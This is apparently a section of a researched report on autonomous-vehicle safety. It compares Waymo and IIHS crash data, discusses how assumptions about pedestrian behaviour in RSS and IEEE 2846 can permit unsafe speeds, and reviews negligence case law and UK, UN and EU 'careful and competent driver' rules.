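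Independent evidence supports the general picture. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, analysed crashes from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It first removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to have reported to the police.

| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
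|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Pedestrian injured | 93% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Anyone injured | 82% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Anyone injured | 81% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | All that a person would report to the police | 68% fewer |

The two figures for injuries of any kind agree closely, although the periods and methods differ. The IIHS gives no separate figure for pedestrians, so the 93 per cent comes from Waymo's own analysis, which others can check against the data Waymo publishes. The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, where streets are denser.

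These rates describe only Waymo's cars. Other companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the kinds of crashes each company has. This comparison covers all the companies, but it cannot show whether any of them is safer than a human driver.

Waymo has also driven less than 1 per cent of the 30 billion miles that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought necessary to prove safety from driving data alone.

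### Crash rates and the assumptions of a proof

A low injury rate does not show that pedestrians behave as a proof assumes, because the rate depends both on how often people do something unexpected and on how well the car deals with it. If someone stepped off the kerb in a way that broke an assumption once every 10,000 miles, the assumption would have failed about 27,000 times over Waymo's mileage. Seven injuries would be compatible with that many failures if the cars had usually been far enough away, or slow enough, to avoid an injury, but they would also be compatible with an assumption that almost never fails.

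One car's good safety record does not show that another is safe if the other relies more heavily on the assumption about pedestrians. If the girl in Santa Monica had behaved identically but the car had been doing 25 mph when she appeared, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, given the same half-second response and hard braking. A manufacturer could not use Waymo's good record to defend a proof that allowed its own car to go that fast.

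A single crash proves little against a designer's assumptions about pedestrians. One girl running out from behind a queue of cars disproves the assumption that nobody ever does, but few designers would defend the assumption in that form. They would say that it happens rarely, or that the car is not responsible when it does. One crash cannot refute either claim, because the first is about frequency and the second is not a prediction.

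To measure how often an assumption fails, researchers would have to count harmless failures as well as crashes, then divide by the number of times it could have failed. For hidden children, they would need to know how many queues of cars the fleet has passed near schools and how many children came out from between the cars. A company could get much of this from its own recordings. After the Santa Monica crash, NHTSA asked Waymo for some of this data, including how many times each of its cars had driven through a school zone, but the space for that answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

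## Standards and law on which behaviour must be foreseen

The developer of a self-driving car must decide in advance which pedestrian behaviour the car will allow for. Technical standards list the kinds of behaviour to consider, and each developer chooses the numerical values. Regulators and courts then judge the resulting driving, including after a crash, mostly by comparing it with that of a careful human driver.

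### What IEEE 2846 asks of a developer

The main standard on the subject is IEEE 2846, *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (2022). It applies to any model of safe driving, including RSS, that relies on assumptions about other road users. It lists the quantities that a developer must limit in a set of common driving situations. IEEE (2022) described seven situations in overview slides from shortly before publication. The table shows the limits on pedestrians, most of which the slides present as samples.

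| Situation | What the developer must limit |
|---|---|
| The car follows her along the road | Hardest braking |
| The car drives next to her | Sideways speed and acceleration, response time |
| She follows the car, which is behind someone else | Forward acceleration, gentlest braking, response time |
| She crosses at or near a crosswalk | Forward speed, rate of turning, response time |
| She comes towards the car along the road | Forward acceleration, gentlest braking, weaving |
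| She is visible at an intersection | Hardest and gentlest braking, rate of turning, response time |
| Something hides her at an intersection | Hardest braking, forward and sideways acceleration, rate of turning |

The same limits apply to cyclists and other vulnerable road users and, except at the crosswalk, to vehicles.

The standard covers road users who break traffic rules, such as people who cross against the signal at a crosswalk or road users who ignore someone else's right of way at an intersection. But its crosswalk situation starts with a person who is already on the road or entering the crosswalk, so it does not specify how fast a car may approach someone who is still waiting at the kerb.

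The slides give every limit as a symbol, such as v_max for maximum speed, and the developer supplies the values. The standard's verification methods also include no pass or fail criteria for a given situation.

IEEE defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Read literally, this covers a great deal, including children running out from between parked cars, which happens often enough to measure. But the definition sets no rate below which a developer may ignore a behaviour. The research that the working group collected also leaves a wide choice of maximum speeds for people on foot, from 1.8 m/s for walkers in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for someone running across an intersection, which is about as fast as any sprinter has ever run.

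Regulators have sometimes set such numbers for cars. The slides cite a German rule that lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set values of this kind. IEEE 2846 contains no equivalent value for how fast a child might run.

The standard also excludes perception and prediction errors, and IEEE warns that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A developer could therefore meet the standard with a car that often fails to recognise pedestrians.

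### Help with choosing the values

A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2025), explains how to identify suitable numbers for the missing values in a particular setting and how to update them as a situation develops. It also explains how to validate the chosen numbers by analysing their effect on the safety model and comparing the result with performance objectives.

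Validation is the most useful of these steps because it examines the car's driving as well as the pedestrian's movements. A limit can seem sensible given data on walking speeds and still let the car pass a school gate at 50 km/h. The analysis will not catch this if its only objective is that the car causes no collisions, as RSS defines cause. Following the practice is voluntary, and IEEE says that doing so does not guarantee overall safety.

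An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds situations and road users to the original standard. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the approved draft was already on sale, and the formal version would follow that summer. At the end of October, IEEE's catalogue still listed the amendment as an approved draft.

The status report also names the working group's eight active voting members: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. All are companies, and no organisation representing pedestrians has a vote. Regulators sometimes attend as observers. Companies have the recordings and the engineers, so it makes sense for them to do much of this work, but they also gain when the assumptions let their cars drive faster.

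### How a developer can comply and still choose a dangerous speed

When a self-driving car drives along a street next to a woman on the pavement, IEEE 2846 requires the developer to assume a maximum speed at which she might move sideways, towards the car.

Certad and colleagues derived such limits from almost three hours of drone recordings on a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. Each limit was the highest value they found in that situation. In 4,416 cases of a pedestrian beside a car, the highest sideways speed was 0.22 m/s. In 1,464 cases of a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, the highest forward speed was 8.24 m/s.

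The sideways limit is as low as 0.22 m/s because this situation includes only people whose paths are not expected to cross the car's. Anyone who turned into the road would belong in the crossing group instead. The limit therefore applies to people who stay on the pavement and cannot be used to estimate how many leave it.

The table uses the earlier clearance formula, V(ρ + v/b), with a response time ρ of 0.5 s and braking b of 8 m/s². V is the pedestrian's assumed speed towards the car's path.

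| Assumed speed towards the car's path | Clearance needed at 50 km/h | Highest speed with 1 m of clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 m/s (beside the car in Aachen) | 0.5 m | 116 km/h |
| 1.4 m/s (walking pace) | 3.1 m | 6 km/h |
| 8.24 m/s (fastest crossing in Aachen) | 18.4 m | May not pass |

A developer who chooses 0.22 m/s can let the car pass the woman at the speed limit with 1 m to spare. If she turns and walks into the road at 1.4 m/s when the car is 10 m away, it hits her at about 43 km/h. If the car had been travelling at 20 km/h, it would have stopped more than 5 m short of her.

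The developer could document every step of this choice. The situation comes from the standard, and the limit is the highest value in more than 4,000 published cases. A more conscientious developer would also apply the crossing limits, because the pedestrian might be about to cross. That reading is better, and Certad and colleagues do include people preparing to cross in the crossing group. But the car would have to recognise that she was preparing to cross. If it switches to the crossing limits only when she turns, it has 10 m left.

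Applying the highest crossing speed to everyone on the pavement does not work either, because the car could not start moving within about 4 m of a pedestrian. Any usable value lies in between, but IEEE 2846 does not specify one.

### The care that drivers owe to people who break the rules

Negligence law, which compensates people for harm caused by carelessness, requires a driver to take the care that a reasonable driver would take in the circumstances. RSS is meant to capture this duty of care. The duty still applies when a pedestrian breaks a rule, although the pedestrian's mistake may reduce her compensation.

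Arizona, where the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, requires pedestrians to yield to traffic when they cross outside a crosswalk. Even then, its traffic code separately requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on the road, and to take proper precautions when they see a child there.

British courts took a similar view in the 1940s. In *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson*, a bus hit a woman who was crossing against the lights, and a stationary taxi had hidden her from the driver. Lord Uthwatt, one of the judges, rejected the idea that drivers may assume everyone else will take reasonable care, because experience shows that many do not. He added that drivers need to anticipate only common follies, not every folly. Unlike his test, which depends on actual behaviour, the assumption about hidden pedestrians in version 6 of the RSS paper depends on how people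 ought to behave.

*Jackson v Murray*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015, closely resembles the example of the child behind a parked vehicle. A 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus on a country road in Scotland and stepped out from behind it, into the path of a car doing about 50 mph (80 km/h). The trial judge found the driver negligent for not slowing for the bus, but held the girl 90 per cent responsible for her injuries. An appeal court reduced her share to 70 per cent, and the Supreme Court to 50 per cent. Under version 6 of RSS, a car could have assumed that she would stay behind the bus, and its share of the blame would have been zero.

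The duty has limits. In *Moore v Poyner*, an English case from the 1970s, a six-year-old ran out from behind a parked coach in front of a car doing about 30 mph. The Court of Appeal found the driver not negligent, because to be sure of missing the boy he would have had to slow down more than the court thought reasonable. This supports Mobileye's argument that society does not expect drivers to be ready for every hidden child.

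Both cases involve a child hidden by a large vehicle, so it would be hard to distinguish them with a formula based on positions and speeds. One difference is that a school minibus that has just stopped is strong evidence that children are about to appear. Britain's Highway Code uses similar reasoning when it tells drivers to pass ice cream vans slowly, since the children around them may not be thinking about traffic.

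British courts also expect less of the children themselves. They compare a child's behaviour with what is reasonable at that age, and they rarely blame a very young child. A designer using RSS can set different limits for children, but under RSS a child who exceeds them is responsible in the same way as an adult.

Negligence is a lower threshold than recklessness. It requires only that the driving fell short of a reasonable driver's, so a moment's inattention can be negligent though it would not be reckless. However, a negligence claim, unlike a reckless driving charge, requires an injury or other damage. If a car drives at 50 km/h past six children with a ball and hits none of them, nobody can sue for negligence, but the driving may still have been reckless.

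### The careful and competent driver

Britain is making this comparison with a good driver a condition of approval for self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

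Before the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and a driver who is safer than average. The second is close to the stated aim of RSS. Parliament chose the careful and competent driver, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to rely only on showing that its car was not to blame.

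The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles. They would have cars follow the Highway Code, predict hazards, adapt to road conditions, and be considerate around pedestrians, children and others at particular risk. A manufacturer would find it hard to reconcile these principles with passing the six children at 50 km/h, even on a road where cars have priority.

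The draft does not specify a safe speed or a pedestrian's top speed. The department considered a numerical target for collisions, but concluded that early deployments would be too small to show whether cars had met it. Participants in public workshops often found "careful and competent" ambiguous, although they could readily describe how such a driver behaves. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version of this standard for automated lane keeping, based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

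In June 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle rules approved similar wording in UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that both require automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Countries such as Canada must write the global technical regulation into domestic law before they can enforce it.

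These rules give manufacturers considerable freedom in how they demonstrate safety. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which summarises the negotiations, reports that the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept of a competent and careful driver, and does not presume that any one approach is better.

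This freedom matters for pedestrians because the choice of model driver can decide the result, as in the dispute between Waymo and Koopman over the Santa Monica crash. If a manufacturer compares only its car's reaction time with a human's once a pedestrian is in view, the approval authority will have to ask about the approach speed.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets rules for fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must document that the driving system poses no unreasonable safety risks to the vehicle's occupants or other road users in the relevant scenarios, which still requires someone to decide which risks are unreasonable.

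The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rules | Benchmark | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK safety principles | Equivalent to careful and competent human drivers | Draft of June 2026; consultation closed on 9 September |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Not in force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Free of unreasonable safety risks | In force since 2022 |

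CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the UK closing date, and Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027. UN News (2026) expected the UN regulation to enter into force within about a month of the June vote. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

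### Who should adapt

Under all these benchmarks, the driver must allow for other people's mistakes. In 2018, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who was involved with the self-driving company Drive.ai, suggested also asking people to behave more safely. When a reporter from The Verge asked him whether self-driving cars could cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick, Ng thought many could if the person was in a crosswalk, but said that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be very dangerous. He proposed working with the government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate", instead of building AI to solve the pogo-stick problem.

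In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes the exchange and writes that he hopes Ng did not really say this. He objects that companies had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and eliminate traffic deaths, and now everyone else would have to change. If asking people to behave better worked, he argues, governments could do it today and save the 35,000 people who die on American roads each year, but people still drive drunk even though it is illegal.

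Brooks compares self-driving cars with driverless trains, whose operators often put glass walls between passengers and the track. He expects cities to confine the cars to certain areas rather than accept poor safety. His sharpest complaint is that the cars would be "licensed to kill you" and victims would be at fault for their own deaths.

Part of this criticism is aimed at the phrase "training bystanders", which comes from the reporter's summary and does not appear in Ng's quoted remarks. Ng's own words are more modest, and some of Brooks's readers defended his idea. One wrote that a car cannot "magically teleport away" from someone who jumps out from behind a parked bus, so other road users need some sense of self-preservation. Another had trained himself to be alert to anyone near the roadside after nearly hitting a pedestrian in Las Vegas. He thought this experience gave Ng's idea some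 merit, although it was an example of a driver adapting, not a pedestrian.

Asking pedestrians to be considerate is easy and may help with adults, but it does not help a designer decide what to assume about a four-year-old or an adult who ignores the request. An assumption that everyone complies will be wrong for these pedestrians, who are the most likely to step in front of the car.

Manheim argued that nobody can drive anywhere without relying on others to follow some rules, which is a better argument for shared assumptions than the hope that people will improve. IEEE (2023), a paper on applying IEEE 2846 to formal models, adds that such models make a car's decisions more transparent and allow engineers to verify them. If a company writes down its assumption that pedestrians never exceed 5 km/h, a regulator can compare the figure with recordings from the streets where the car drives. If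 Uber had written down its software's assumption that people cross only at crosswalks, a reviewer could have rejected that assumption before the car went on the road.

Brooks's complaint about blame is strongest when the same number affects both how the car may drive and who is to blame, as the limits on pedestrians' movements do in RSS. A manufacturer that assumes tighter limits can therefore let its car drive faster and, under the model, bears less responsibility for collisions.

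Courts do not have to accept that allocation. The girl in *Jackson v Murray* made a serious mistake, but the driver was still liable for half of her damages. Regulators could keep the two purposes apart by requiring manufacturers to disclose the values their cars use, while letting courts decide who is responsible. If a manufacturer assumed an unrealistically low maximum pedestrian speed, that value would then be evidence against it instead of a defence.
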